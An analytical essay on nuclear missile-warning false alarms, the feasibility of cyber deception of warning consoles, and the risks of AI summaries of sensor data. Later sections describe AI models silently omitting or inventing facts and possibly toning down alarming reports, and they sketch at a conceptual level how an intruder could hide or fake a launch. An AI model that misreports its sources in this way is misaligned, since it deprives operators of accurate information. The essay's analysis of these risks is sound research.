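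SAC's staff phoned NORAD, where the crew saw no missiles. The false numbers never appeared on NORAD's own screen, which received its information by another route. Hart and Goldwater report that within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different numbers from one another. The 220 missiles that had supposedly landed were especially hard to believe, since nothing had exploded.

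The phone call revealed the fault in June because the false data entered downstream of NORAD's display, so NORAD and SAC saw different things. In November the false data had entered upstream of NORAD's display, and a call would only have confirmed that both screens showed an attack. A crew facing a false display does not know which situation it is in. Comparing the displays with the sensors worked both times because both faults were downstream of the sensors.

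Deciding that the attack was false did not end the alert. SAC told its bomber crews to shut down their engines but kept them in their aircraft. According to Hart and Goldwater, the duty officer at the Pentagon called the emergency conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the call also led an airborne command post in the Pacific to take off as a precaution, after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no attack.

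The fault had appeared before, on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act. Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a talking paper for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, lists what the incidents had in common, including sudden jumps to large numbers such as 200, 2,000 and 2,020.

The third incident happened on 6 June because NORAD's engineers had deliberately reproduced the fault. They had installed a program to stop false messages, but it did not catch this one. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, and the bomber crews started their engines again. The alert lasted 17 minutes, about half as long as before.

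Until then, NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other command posts. Hart and Goldwater describe several changes. NORAD added a display of its outgoing messages and software to check that each message still matched the original data after preparation. It also removed the space for the number of missiles from the line checks. SAC had required its duty officer to alert the bomber force at any sign of attack. Under most conditions, the officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with the data coming directly from the sensors first.

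Officials disagreed about how dangerous the false messages had been. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, and thought the system as a whole had worked because people had judged the false data correctly. The GAO report says the messages "nearly caused an international crisis", and in testimony in 1985, GAO added that American forces had come uncomfortably close to premature reactions. These views can both be right, because starting a bomber's engines is far from launching an attack, but the Soviet Union might have noticed the preparations and begun its own. When journalists asked the Pentagon at the time whether this could set off a chain reaction, an official would not rule it out, according to the National Security Archive.

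### Petrov's judgement in 1983

In both American incidents, the sensors were accurate and the error arose in the computers behind them. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system itself produced the false alarm, reporting the launch of one American Minuteman missile and then four more. The usual explanation is that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

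The officer on duty was Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel at a secret site outside Moscow. He had about ten minutes to decide whether the alarm was real, according to Russia Matters. He was also a software engineer who spent most of his time improving the warning system's software, so he knew its weaknesses better than most duty officers. He told his superiors that the alarm was false.

According to Physics Today, Petrov later explained that he expected the United States to begin a nuclear war with a barrage of missiles rather than five, and that he did not trust the satellites. Ground radar, which he considered more reliable, showed nothing unusual, but it could have detected real missiles only some minutes after the satellites did. So at first he had to rely largely on his sense of what a real attack would look like.

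Petrov's expectation that a real attack would be massive was weaker evidence of a false alarm than a working sensor that shows nothing. The same reasoning would not have exposed the simulation of November 1979, which showed the sort of mass attack he expected. It would also have led him to dismiss a real attack that began with a few missiles.

What is known about how Petrov reasoned that night comes mainly from his own later account. Pavel Podvig, the arms-control specialist who runs the research project Russian Nuclear Forces (2022), sees no reason to doubt it. A semi-official Russian history offers some separate evidence for the false alarm itself. It mentions a serious false alarm that led to a "stern conversation" between the defence minister and the system's chief designer, but dates it to July 1983, which Podvig thinks may be a mistake.

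Podvig disputes the popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Once the computer had classified the signals as a launch, it automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command, whatever Petrov thought. At least three more levels of command would have assessed it, and Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised it as false. Even if none had, the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command that prepared the forces to retaliate. In his account, the Soviet Union would not have launched anything until nuclear weapons exploded on its territory.

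Petrov's call still mattered as evidence for his superiors. The system's designers were proud that computers rather than people made the assessment, so it took some courage to phone them and insist that the computer was wrong. Podvig accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had said nothing or confirmed the alarm.

### Why a hidden attack is harder to notice

In the false warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983, displays showed missiles that did not exist. Each warning began with an alarm, so the crew knew when to check and what to look for. Because there were no missiles, working sensors elsewhere in the system were bound to contradict the screen. When a display conceals what is happening, no alarm prompts the crew to check. Contradictory evidence may exist, but the crew has no particular reason to look for it.

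If the chip at NORAD had failed the other way and turned every digit into a zero, nobody would have noticed for most of the year, because the messages contained zeros anyway. During a real attack, SAC's screen would have shown the same row of zeros as on any quiet night. The regular messages would still have arrived and confirmed that the line was open, even though the numbers in them were false.

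SAC would probably still have found out about the attack, because NORAD's own crew would have seen it and presumably reported it by phone. Hart and Goldwater also explain that the satellites and one type of radar sent their data directly to all four main command posts. But the other radars reported only to NORAD, so SAC could not have used them as a check. And if the false zeros had entered before NORAD's display, as the test data did in November 1979, NORAD's crew would not have seen the attack either. Detecting it would then have depended on somebody paying attention to the data from the direct lines.

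Three Mile Island is the closest of these cases to concealment, because the light was reassuring while water poured out of the reactor. The operators took 142 minutes to stop the leak, whereas the crews in November 1979 rejected the false attack in six or eight. The kind of false display can't explain the whole gap, because a warning crew mainly has to decide whether a report is true, while the reactor operators were trying to control a complicated machine during an emergency. The light hid where the trouble was, but the operators knew that something was wrong, an advantage they would not have had in a fully concealed attack.

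A rule that guards against faked attacks can make real ones easier to hide. Two independent warning channels might each have a 1 per cent chance of giving a false alarm and a 1 per cent chance of missing a real attack. If a crew acts only when both channels report an attack, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.01 per cent, but the chance of a miss rises to about 2 per cent. If it acts when either channel reports one, the two figures swap. Under the first rule, an intruder has to corrupt both channels to fake an attack, but only one channel to hide a real attack. SAC's decision to compare sources before alerting its bombers was a step towards the first rule. That was sensible after two false alarms in four days, but it does little to stop an intruder from hiding an attack.

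The crews' record is also weak evidence that they can tell a false warning from a real one. Between January 1979 and June 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD's warning system prompted 3,703 routine conferences, or nearly seven a day. Another 147 conferences, about one every four days, dealt with possible threats to North America. Four incidents led to an emergency conference, and two of those came from false data inside NORAD's own computers. None of the warnings came from an attack, so a crew that answered "false" every time without looking would have been right every time.

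The incidents therefore show that crews can reject a false warning, but not how reliably they would recognise a true one. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the command posts had decided that the June data were wrong. They asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first. Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause people to ignore a real one. An enemy planning a first strike could try to cause a few false alarms beforehand, so that the crews would blame the same fault when the real missiles appeared.

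A handful of incidents is also too few to show what share of crews would notice a false display. Most involved one or a few crews on a single day, and cases that nobody noticed are missing from the record. Simulator experiments suit this question better, because the experimenter knows which readings are false and can show the same ones to many crews. The results would depend heavily on what counted as noticing. The crew at Three Mile Island knew within minutes that the reactor was in trouble, but took more than two hours to act on the right valve. That crew would count as a success if experimenters recorded only whether operators realised something was wrong. To help judge attacks like Stuxnet, experimenters would also have to record whether operators identified the false reading, how long they took, and whether they suspected tampering or blamed faulty equipment, as the engineers at Natanz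 did.

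## Could a missile-warning console be deceived in the same way?

Missile-warning consoles have shown attacks that weren't happening, in 1979 because of a misdirected test and in 1980 because of a faulty chip. Experts disagree about whether an intruder could cause such a display on purpose and keep it convincing until somebody acted on it. Hiding a real launch would be easier in some ways and harder in others.

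### Why the precedent might carry over

Much of the debate goes back to *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a study by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon. After 18 months and more than 50 briefings, its members concluded that the United States could not be confident that its critical computer systems would work under attack from a sophisticated opponent. They wrote that commanders in a major war "may rapidly lose trust in the information" they receive.

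Part of the Board's evidence came from exercises in which the Pentagon's own hackers played the enemy. Using tools that anyone could download, the hackers typically caused so much disruption that the exercise had to restart without them. The Board noted that nobody had tested most of the nuclear systems from end to end against the most capable attackers. Congress has since required yearly checks of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

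The exercises involved military networks in general, so they are weak evidence about the warning system. In their foreword to Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer's study, three leaders of the Nuclear Threat Initiative interpreted the Board's findings to mean that commanders could face false warnings of attack.

The computers that handle nuclear warning are almost certainly cut off from the internet, but so were those at Natanz. Stuxnet probably reached them on a USB drive or something similar. In 2008 an infected flash drive also got malware into classified American military networks, according to the Defense Science Board. *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (Futter, 2016), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that isolated nuclear systems are "by no means invulnerable".

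An attacker can also tamper with equipment before it reaches a guarded site. The Board's example is a Soviet operation the Americans called Gunman. Sixteen electric typewriters with hidden Soviet transmitters reached American diplomatic buildings in Moscow and Leningrad between 1976 and 1984, and sent out nearly every letter typed on them. The Americans learned of the operation only because an allied service tipped them off. Even then, about 25 engineers worked six days a week, using X-rays, to find the altered part. The Board thought a modern equivalent was very feasible, in the form of a computer chip that passes every test and gives wrong results only when it receives a particular input.

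The flash drive and the typewriters show that spies can get into closely guarded places and stay there for years. As far as is known, neither operation changed what anyone saw on a screen, which is harder to do.

Old equipment has given the warning system some protection. General Robert Kehler, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2013 that much of nuclear command and control was a legacy system, and that some of it was "point to point, hard-wired", which made an attack from outside very difficult. He also said he was very concerned about a possible cyberattack on it. Futter argues that modernisation makes systems faster and more capable but adds software, and therefore more flaws for an intruder to use. In *Nuclear Crisis Management for the Information Age*, Cimbala and Lowther likewise worry that America's current move to digital NC3 could let an adversary "either introduce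 false positives or hide inbound weapons".

The political scientists Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, explain why an undetected deception could be especially dangerous. Suppose one government has secretly disabled another's ability to see an attack coming. It cannot use this as a threat without revealing the intrusion. The victim keeps relying on a warning system that no longer works, so in a crisis it takes risks it would otherwise avoid. The attacker, confident of its advantage, sees no need to back down either. Each side has reason to expect the other to give way.

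Some writers also argue from past accidents that a missile-warning console could be deceived in the same way. Futter quotes the computer scientist Peter Neumann: "If an event can happen accidentally, it often could be caused intentionally." Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer ask whether false warnings could reach NORAD's screens in a crisis, answer "Absolutely," and cite the false alarms of 1980 and 1983.

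This argument is weaker than it seems, because crews rejected the accidental false displays within minutes. An intruder would have to cause a false display at a chosen time and ensure that crews still believed it after checking it against other evidence. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that what happens by mistake could happen on purpose, but add that an attacker would first have to solve formidable problems of intelligence, planning and control.

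### Why a warning system is a harder target

According to Lindsay, anyone attacking NC3 would need long reconnaissance, experts on the particular equipment, and an understanding of how its users would react when it malfunctioned. They would also need a way to monitor the intrusion and send it new instructions. He points out that Stuxnet took years of careful preparation, and its target was only a plant that made nuclear fuel.

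Natanz was a convenient target. It used commercial Siemens controllers, which an attacker could buy and study, and it repeated the same arrangement of 164 centrifuges, whereas a national warning system is largely one of a kind. The centrifuges were also meant to run in the same way for months, which gave the overpressure code the stable period it needed. Conditions are much less stable in a nuclear crisis. Lindsay notes that armed forces modify their systems and switch to modes reserved for wartime, so access that an intruder gained in peacetime may stop working when he needs it.

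Stuxnet's makers could also try again a month later if one attempt broke no centrifuges, or change their method, as they did in 2009. Someone trying to deceive a warning crew during a crisis gets one attempt. He cannot properly rehearse it on the live system without risking discovery, and a copy would be only as accurate as his intelligence about the real system.

Warning crews also differ from the engineers at Natanz, who could blame the failures on bad centrifuges. A large part of a warning crew's job is comparing one source with another.

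Lindsay argues that commanders would want tests and rehearsals before relying on such an operation, and a great deal of assurance before a first strike. If the deception failed, the victim would see the missiles coming and could launch its own. Lindsay thinks a surprise attack in peacetime, based on complete confidence in having disabled the other side, "strains credibility".

But the same author lists overconfidence as another possible route to nuclear war, because an attacker may wrongly believe that a cyber operation has worked. Caution also gives an attacker more reason to avoid depending on a deception than to avoid preparing one. Gartzke and Lindsay expect the stronger side in an unequal nuclear rivalry to break into the weaker side's systems almost routinely, in case deterrence fails. An intrusion could therefore be in place for years without anyone having decided to use it.

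Most of the case against a similar deception working on a missile-warning console is about cost, which a few states could afford. The Defense Science Board ranked attackers in six tiers. Those in the top two can spend billions of dollars and several years creating weaknesses in systems that are otherwise well protected. The Board named the United States, China and Russia as examples, and these countries also have the most interest in one another's warning systems. Expense probably rules out most other attackers.

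### Hiding a real launch

A missile-warning console's normal display is easy to imitate because it may show no attack for years. Stuxnet replayed recorded readings at Natanz because the gas pressure there normally fluctuated. To hide an attack from a warning crew, an intruder would only need to stop new reports from reaching the screen.

The data behind the console change more often. There were nearly seven routine conferences a day in 1979 and 1980, so a crew that heard nothing for a week would have known that something had broken. But a deception would have to last only about half an hour, the flight time of a missile from Russia. If the conferences came at random times, about 87 per cent of half-hours passed without one, so a crew would have had no reason to find that much silence strange.

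Hiding a missile attack is difficult because the attacker has to silence every warning channel at once. Suppose the missiles would pass through the view of the infrared satellites and three radars, and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of silencing each of these four channels. If the chances are independent, he silences all four only 66 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), which leaves about one chance in three that at least one channel reports the attack. The silence also has to begin before the first rocket engine ignites and last until the victim can no longer respond.

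Silencing some of the channels might still help an attacker if the crew waits for both satellites and radar to report an attack. The crew might then see launches in the satellite data and nothing on radar. Unlike a display that shows all is well, that mismatch would give them a reason to investigate. But a president may have less than ten minutes to decide, and a few minutes of argument about which data to believe would use up much of that time.

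Even a perfectly hidden attack would be discovered when the first warhead exploded. The United States and Russia keep their weapons on land, at sea and in the air so that some would survive a surprise attack and could strike back. Hiding the launch would mainly stop the victim from firing its land-based missiles and getting its bombers off the ground before the warheads landed.

An attacker gains more from deceiving a country that has only a few weapons, because a surprise strike might destroy nearly all of them. Gartzke and Lindsay therefore consider unequal pairs, such as the United States and North Korea, the most dangerous. A small nuclear power probably also has fewer sensors to silence. But Futter argues that less sophisticated systems are less vulnerable to cyberattack, so a country with simple equipment may be hard to deceive this way even though it is weak in other ways.

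### What happened to Syria's radars in 2007?

The nearest thing to a military precedent for concealment is Israel's 2007 bombing of a suspected nuclear site at al-Kibar in Syria. Israel used F-15s and F-16s, which are not stealth aircraft, yet Syria's air defences did not stop them.

Futter describes the "alleged use" of a computer program called Suter. He quotes the journalist David Fulghum, who wrote in *Aviation Week* that such a program lets an attacker "see what enemy sensors see", take control as the system's administrator, and direct the sensors so that approaching aircraft do not appear. If this happened, Syrian crews were looking at working screens that showed no bombers while the bombers flew past. That would be a clearer case of concealment than anything known from Natanz, where it is uncertain who was watching.

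The evidence that the Israelis put a false picture on Syrian radar screens is thin. Futter says it remains unclear how the program worked. Somebody might have beamed code into a radar from the air, or broken into the system before the raid. Lindsay writes only that the Israelis "reportedly" used cyber operations to disable the air defences, which could equally mean that the screens went blank. Both cite the same article by Fulghum, so they are not independent sources. Neither cites a Syrian operator, a copy of the software or an official confirmation. Ordinary jamming could also explain why the defences failed. With Stuxnet, by contrast, analysts could read the code and check one another's work.

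Later statements about the raid tend to lose this caution. Futter calls the use of Suter alleged, but writes a few pages later that the raid "demonstrated the vulnerabilities of early warning and communications". *Nuclear Weapons in the Cyber Age* (Futter 2016), a shorter paper for the Valdai Club, a Russian discussion forum, again calls the use of Suter alleged, but then says that Stuxnet and the raid both show that isolated systems could be compromised "in a worst case scenario". Stuxnet does show this, but the raid is only a reason to suspect it.

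Even if the story is true, Syria's air defences were a much easier target than a missile-warning system. In the story, the attackers had to deceive only radars, whose readings could not be checked against infrared satellites. Syria had probably bought the equipment from Russia, and other countries used it too, so an attacker may have been able to study it elsewhere. The deception also had to work only while a few aircraft flew in and out, and a failure would have endangered some Israeli aircraft rather than risked a nuclear war.

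Other air campaigns do not offer a better example either. According to Futter, the Obama administration considered a computer attack on Libya's air defences in 2011. The plan was to cut communications and keep the warning radars from gathering information and passing it to missile batteries. Like most victims of industrial attacks, Libyan operators would have been missing data, and they would probably have known it.

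### Faking a launch

Dual phenomenology, the practice of checking for an attack with two different kinds of sensor, helps most against an intruder who invents an attack, because the intruder has to produce matching false data from both. When an infrared satellite reports a launch, the warning centre can use the time, place and rough direction to work out which radars should detect the missile and roughly when. If one of those radars is working and detects nothing, the satellite report is probably wrong.

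A forger would therefore have to supply a matching radar track, at the right moment, for every radar the missile should pass. Calculating the tracks is much easier than getting them into several sites with different equipment. The simulated attack of November 1979 had no matching radar tracks.

A crisis can make a fake easier to believe. A crew that sees 200 missiles on its screens on a calm day has good reason to suspect the computer, but during a confrontation with Russia the same display would fit what everyone already feared.

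Dual phenomenology is also weakest just after a launch. Satellites can detect a rocket's exhaust soon after liftoff, but a distant radar can't detect the missile until it rises above the radar's horizon. Until then, an empty radar screen is not evidence against a launch. The American warning team reportedly has three minutes to give its first assessment, so it may have to do so when only the satellites could have detected anything.

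A forger who controlled only the satellite data could exploit this gap to start an alert, but he would have trouble sustaining it. Once the missiles should have come into radar view, each working radar that detected nothing would be evidence that the warning was false. The deception would be easier to sustain if the radars were out of order, because the lack of detections would then not be evidence against an attack.

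The check compares two reports about objects in the sky, so it works only if the reports still match what the sensors sent. It does not stop somebody from changing both reports once they are data in a computer.

Intruders can also do harm without creating a convincing false display. Futter cites the security writers Peter Singer and Allan Friedman, who think that even if only a small proportion of attacks succeeded, commanders would doubt anything that came from a computer. If technicians found malware in a warning centre during a crisis, the screens might still be accurate, but the crew would have a reason to dismiss a true warning.

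How leaders would respond to such doubts is less clear. Cimbala and Lowther fear that a government about to lose trustworthy data would prefer to strike first. Gartzke and Lindsay think it might instead conclude that it was weaker than it had believed, and seek a compromise. No real case supports either prediction. The false alarms provide some evidence, since Lindsay counts hundreds or perhaps thousands of them and none led to a launch. But he leaves open whether this was due to luck or good organisation, and the crews in those cases did not suspect that an enemy had broken into their computers.

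### The software that both channels share

The protection that two kinds of sensor give depends on what lies between the sensors and the crew. A simple calculation shows why, using probabilities assumed only for illustration.

Suppose an intruder has a 1 per cent chance of corrupting the satellite channel and a 1 per cent chance of corrupting the radar channel, and the two are independent. The chance that both are wrong is

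0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01 per cent.

That is one in 10,000. Now suppose that both channels pass through a fusion layer, software that merges their reports into a single picture, and that the intruder has a 0.5 per cent chance of corrupting it. If he succeeds, the crew sees both channels agree on something false, whatever the sensors detected. If he fails, he can still corrupt both channels separately. The total chance is

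0.005 + (0.995 × 0.0001) = 0.0051, or 0.51 per cent.

The risk is now about 51 times as high, at roughly one in 200. The fusion layer, a common-mode failure point like those in the earlier cases, accounts for 98 per cent of that risk, although it is only half as likely to be corrupted as either channel.

The table shows what happens to the 0.51 per cent if the designers change one thing at a time.

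| Change to the system | Chance that the crew sees a consistent false picture |
|---|---|
| None | 0.51% |
| Each sensor channel becomes ten times harder to corrupt | 0.50% |
| A third independent kind of sensor feeds the same software | 0.50% |
| The fusion layer becomes twice as hard to corrupt | 0.26% |
| The crew can also read one sensor directly | 0.015% |

Better sensors, or more of them, make almost no difference if all the data go through the same software. A direct line from one sensor helps far more, even though that sensor can be corrupted too. The last row assumes that the intruder doesn't tamper with the line itself, so he would have to corrupt that sensor and also either the fusion layer or the other sensor. Direct lines of this kind helped expose the false attack warning of November 1979.

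The most doubtful assumption is that the satellites and radars fail independently. Sunlight reflected off a cloud can fool a satellite without making a radar error more likely, but an intruder who has corrupted one channel may well try to corrupt the other. He may have stolen a password that works in both places, or tampered with a part that one company supplies to both, even though the sensors rely on different physics. Suppose that corrupting the satellites raises his chance of corrupting the radars from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. The chance that both are wrong is then 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5 per cent, which is about as bad as adding the fusion layer was.

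Lindsay recommends using different kinds of system as well as spare ones, so that no single technique works against all of them. He notes, however, that varied systems are harder to connect, and that redundancy costs money and gives people more information to process. A crew with three minutes cannot study the raw output of every satellite and radar, so warning centres use fusion software to combine it. Any program that does this job, including AI that merges or summarises the data, becomes a component that the channels share.

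## What changes when operators read an AI summary instead of sensor data?

The Pentagon wants AI that can combine data from many sensors on space and missile threats and show operators the result within five seconds. Its Defense Innovation Unit, which adapts commercial technology for the armed forces, gave companies until 24 September 2026 to propose designs. An operator using such a system would mostly see what the software selected and would rarely have time to look at the underlying data. The software could therefore produce a false display even without an attacker, by leaving out information or adding false information.

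### The Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine

Existing tools have trouble telling apart objects that are close together and tracking new threats, according to DIU's solicitation, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The software DIU wants would take in live video, satellite images, radar data, maps and classified intelligence reports, and look for patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". Data would normally arrive at about 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to about five gigabytes. DIU allows up to five seconds between receiving the data and showing the result, but would prefer two.

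Operators would get visual displays and alerts, each alert with a confidence score estimating how likely it is to be correct. Other computers would receive the findings directly, to drive command-and-control systems. DIU wants the alerts to work with an analyst who takes part in each decision, with a person who only supervises, or in "automated workflows". In an automated workflow, a false picture could lead to action before anyone had seen it.

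DIU also asks for safeguards. The software has to show its reasoning and record where each piece of information came from. Companies must give the government enough documentation to evaluate their models and training data. Good records of those sources would let an investigator reconstruct a bad alert the next day, but a crew with three minutes could check very few of them.

The solicitation mentions neither nuclear weapons nor NC3. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) connected the project with missile defence, where operators have to decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. A false alert there might waste an interceptor, which is far less serious than starting a nuclear war. But a nuclear warning centre also has to combine satellite and radar data quickly, and DIU says a successful prototype could lead to a production contract that other parts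 of the department could use. The project shows what the Pentagon thinks companies can build, but it is not evidence that any nuclear warning crew uses such software.

### What is public about AI in nuclear warning?

The United States does not seem to be rushing to put modern AI into its nuclear operations. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat". The one nuclear use they mention is protecting nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) from cyberattack.

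The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) notes that automation and AI have been part of nuclear weapons systems for decades, and expects the use of modern machine learning to grow. The closest public example to a warning crew's work is software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. Agahi describes it as using an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* reports that the Air Force also wants AI to bring together maintenance data on its missiles from about 60 separate systems, but that project does not involve detecting other countries' missiles.

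Senior officers want to make more use of AI. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, has said that the military must combine data from space sensors with intelligence, and that AI can flag signs of change long before an analyst would (GovCIO Media, *Stratcom Commander*). He also said that AI would not replace people for key decisions. A paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *2026 on the precipice* (2026) also argues for building AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) while keeping "meaningful human control".

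None of these accounts describes a warning crew that works from AI summaries. The summaries may instead affect nuclear decisions through intelligence about an adversary's plans. SCSP's *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), a paper from an American think tank, describes growing interest in using AI to spot such plans early, because it can process so much data. Suppose a government reads in an AI summary on Monday that Russia is preparing to attack. If missiles appear on a warning screen on Tuesday, the crew will more readily believe they are real. If the summary had wrongly described a quiet week, the crew would be more likely to doubt them.

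China and the United States publicly agreed in November 2024 that people must control nuclear weapons. But a president could keep sole authority to launch and still base the decision on an AI summary that nobody had checked. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams asks what human control amounts to if leaders depend on assessments that AI produced.

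### How much could a person check?

DIU's figures give a sense of the scale. At the middle of the normal range, 25 megabytes, or 25 million bytes, arrive each minute. A person reads about 250 words a minute. At six bytes a word, for five letters and a space, that is 1,500 bytes, or 1.5 kilobytes:

25,000,000 / 1,500 = 16,667

Data arrives about 17,000 times faster than a person could read it as text. In three minutes, a crew would receive 75 megabytes and could read 750 words. In a burst of five gigabytes a minute, data arrives over three million times faster than a person could read it.

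The ratio only illustrates the scale, because most of the data are not text. One satellite image may take up several megabytes, yet a trained analyst can see within seconds whether it shows a rocket plume. Nobody read all the data before AI either. Warning crews have long depended on software that turns signals into event reports.

The older software mostly follows rules that engineers wrote, such as a threshold for brightness or speed. An engineer can look up the threshold and work out which signals will fall below it. A large language model, the kind of AI that writes text, learns from examples what to include, so nobody can look up everything it will leave out. DIU has not said that its system must use such a model. Its list of acceptable methods also includes image recognition and predictive analytics, which often learn from examples too.

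A summary's content also affects how hard it is to check. Suppose it reads: "One object rising from the North Atlantic. No other unusual activity." An operator can test the first sentence by pulling up the radar track, but would have to go through everything else that came in to test the second. If one of 1,000 reports contradicts the summary, an operator who has time to open ten at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

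An omission leaves nothing in the summary for a reader to question, and researchers who build tools to find omissions face the same difficulty. According to *OmitEHR* (2026), a study of hospital summaries, such a tool has to identify which facts in the original record matter. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), another tool for finding omissions, also works from the source rather than the summary.

### Three ways a summary becomes a false display

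A summary can mislead its readers because somebody falsified its inputs, somebody tampered with the software, or the software made a mistake on its own. The table assumes that only one of these has happened.

| What went wrong | Does the summary match its inputs? | Do the inputs match the world? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody falsified the inputs | Yes | No |
| Somebody tampered with the model or its software | No | Yes |
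| An untampered model omitted or invented something | No | Yes |

Even a perfectly faithful AI summary can be wrong if its inputs are false. Faithfulness is the degree to which a summary matches its sources, without additions or material omissions. An AI that received the replayed pressure readings during Stuxnet's overpressure attack would have faithfully reported that the plant was healthy.

Tampering with the model or the software around it does the opposite, leaving the sensor data correct but making the summary wrong. Rerunning the summary on a second computer would not reveal the error if that computer had the same altered model. fast16 tampered with engineers' simulations in this way. Like the fusion layer, the model is also a common-mode failure point.

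An error by a model that nobody has tampered with can look exactly like sabotage. Omitting a real launch from the summary has the same effect as concealing it, and including a launch that never happened has the same effect as fabricating one. Operators could detect either error by comparing the summary with the raw sensor data. If the sensor data itself has been falsified, that comparison doesn't help, and the crew needs an independent source of information about the outside world.

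### How faithful are current summaries?

The best recent measurements come from medicine, where experts can compare a summary with a full record. *OmitEHR* used records of 5,000 admissions to a large academic hospital. It trained a program to recognize which sentences in a record doctors tend to include in a summary, using summaries that doctors wrote before AI was common. The program then looked for such sentences that an AI summary had left out.

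Two doctors reviewed the results for 25 admissions without knowing which method had found each omission. They confirmed an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary. This figure includes any omission that at least one doctor accepted, so a stricter rule would lower it. It also covers only omissions that the program found, and the program may have missed others. A method that used a language model to search for omissions found 3.3 per summary, which is a reason to be careful about using one language model to check another.

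The program took 17.7 to 19.5 seconds for each summary, more than three times DIU's limit. A warning system could show the summary first and what it left out later, but operators would then see the incomplete version for at least 15 seconds.

AI summaries are also weak on numbers. *Faithful by Design* (2026) tested three models on summarizing clinical trials for several kinds of reader. One person scored 51 pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (clearly unfaithful) to 3 (fully faithful). Factual accuracy averaged 2.29, and numerical results were often imprecise or wrong.

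An average of 2.29 doesn't show how many summaries were badly wrong, which a warning crew would need to know. Every summary could have scored either 2 or 3, with 29 per cent fully accurate and none badly wrong. The average would be the same if every summary scored either 1 or 3, with about 65 per cent fully accurate and 35 per cent containing a clear violation. There was also only one scorer, so we can't tell how far another person would have agreed.

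An AI answer can read well even when it leaves out something important. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts examined AI answers to questions about research. Some omissions left an answer "seemingly plausible but unusable in practice". One answer didn't mention that a computing problem grew exponentially, which was the main limitation and the cause of all the other limitations.

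Models also sometimes depart from a source for reasons largely unrelated to its length or difficulty. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) attributes some silent departures to alignment training, in which developers shape how a model behaves. Its tests included one-sentence summaries, and one experiment compared 19 models across three kinds of task. The commercial models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have since overtaken. If that explanation is right, a model might tone down a warning report that seems implausible or alarming, and a report of a genuine attack would seem both.

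AI models also still invent details. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models named software packages that do not exist, using about 40,000 answers from each. The share of invented packages among those mentioned ranged from 3.63 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini. The best model in a comparable 2024 study had a rate of 3.59 per cent, so the lowest rate had barely changed, although the worst models had improved.

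GPT-5.4-mini did best on a different measure, with invented packages in only 2.15 per cent of its responses to all requests. But it refused 31.5 per cent of the requests, and the rate among those it answered was about 3.1 per cent. A model that refuses uncertain requests will invent less, though in a warning centre a refusal could leave the crew without information.

A summary can also mislead a warning crew by leaving out a gap in its inputs, such as a radar that has stopped sending data. "No missiles on radar" is informative only if the radar is working. NORAD's crews could reject the false attack warning of November 1979 partly because they knew their sensors were working. A crew reading a summary that left out a dead radar would lose that advantage, even if every sentence in the summary were true.

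All these tests used documents or code, so it is unclear how the rates would carry over to satellite and radar data. A system built for one narrow task may do much better than a general model. But the Maven Smart System, the American military's AI platform for intelligence and targeting, did poorly in 2024 Pentagon data cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time overall. Image recognition may have improved since then.

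### What a confidence score can mean

DIU wants a confidence score on every alert, which would help operators if the scores were calibrated, meaning that about 90 per cent of the alerts scored at 90 per cent turn out to be right. A weather forecaster can check this within a few months because it rains often enough, but nuclear attacks are too rare for anyone to check it for attack warnings.

The AI's scores are hard to check partly because there are so few warnings to test them on. Testers would need about 3,000 alerts scored at 99.9 per cent, all of them correct, to show with 95 per cent confidence that such alerts are wrong no more than once in a thousand times. NORAD held 147 threat conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, and at that rate collecting 3,000 alerts would take about 30 years. None of those conferences was prompted by an attack, and if the same were true of the test alerts,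 they would show only how well the software handles false alarms.

Developers would have to fill the gap with simulated attacks, and DIU counts the ability to use synthetic data in a company's favour. That creates a subtler problem. Suppose half of the events in the training data are attacks, and the software learns to give a certain pattern a score of 90 per cent. In the training data, the pattern is then nine times as common among attacks as among harmless events. Now suppose that in real life only one event in 10,000 is an attack. The odds that the pattern means an attack are

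9 × (1 / 9,999) = 0.0009

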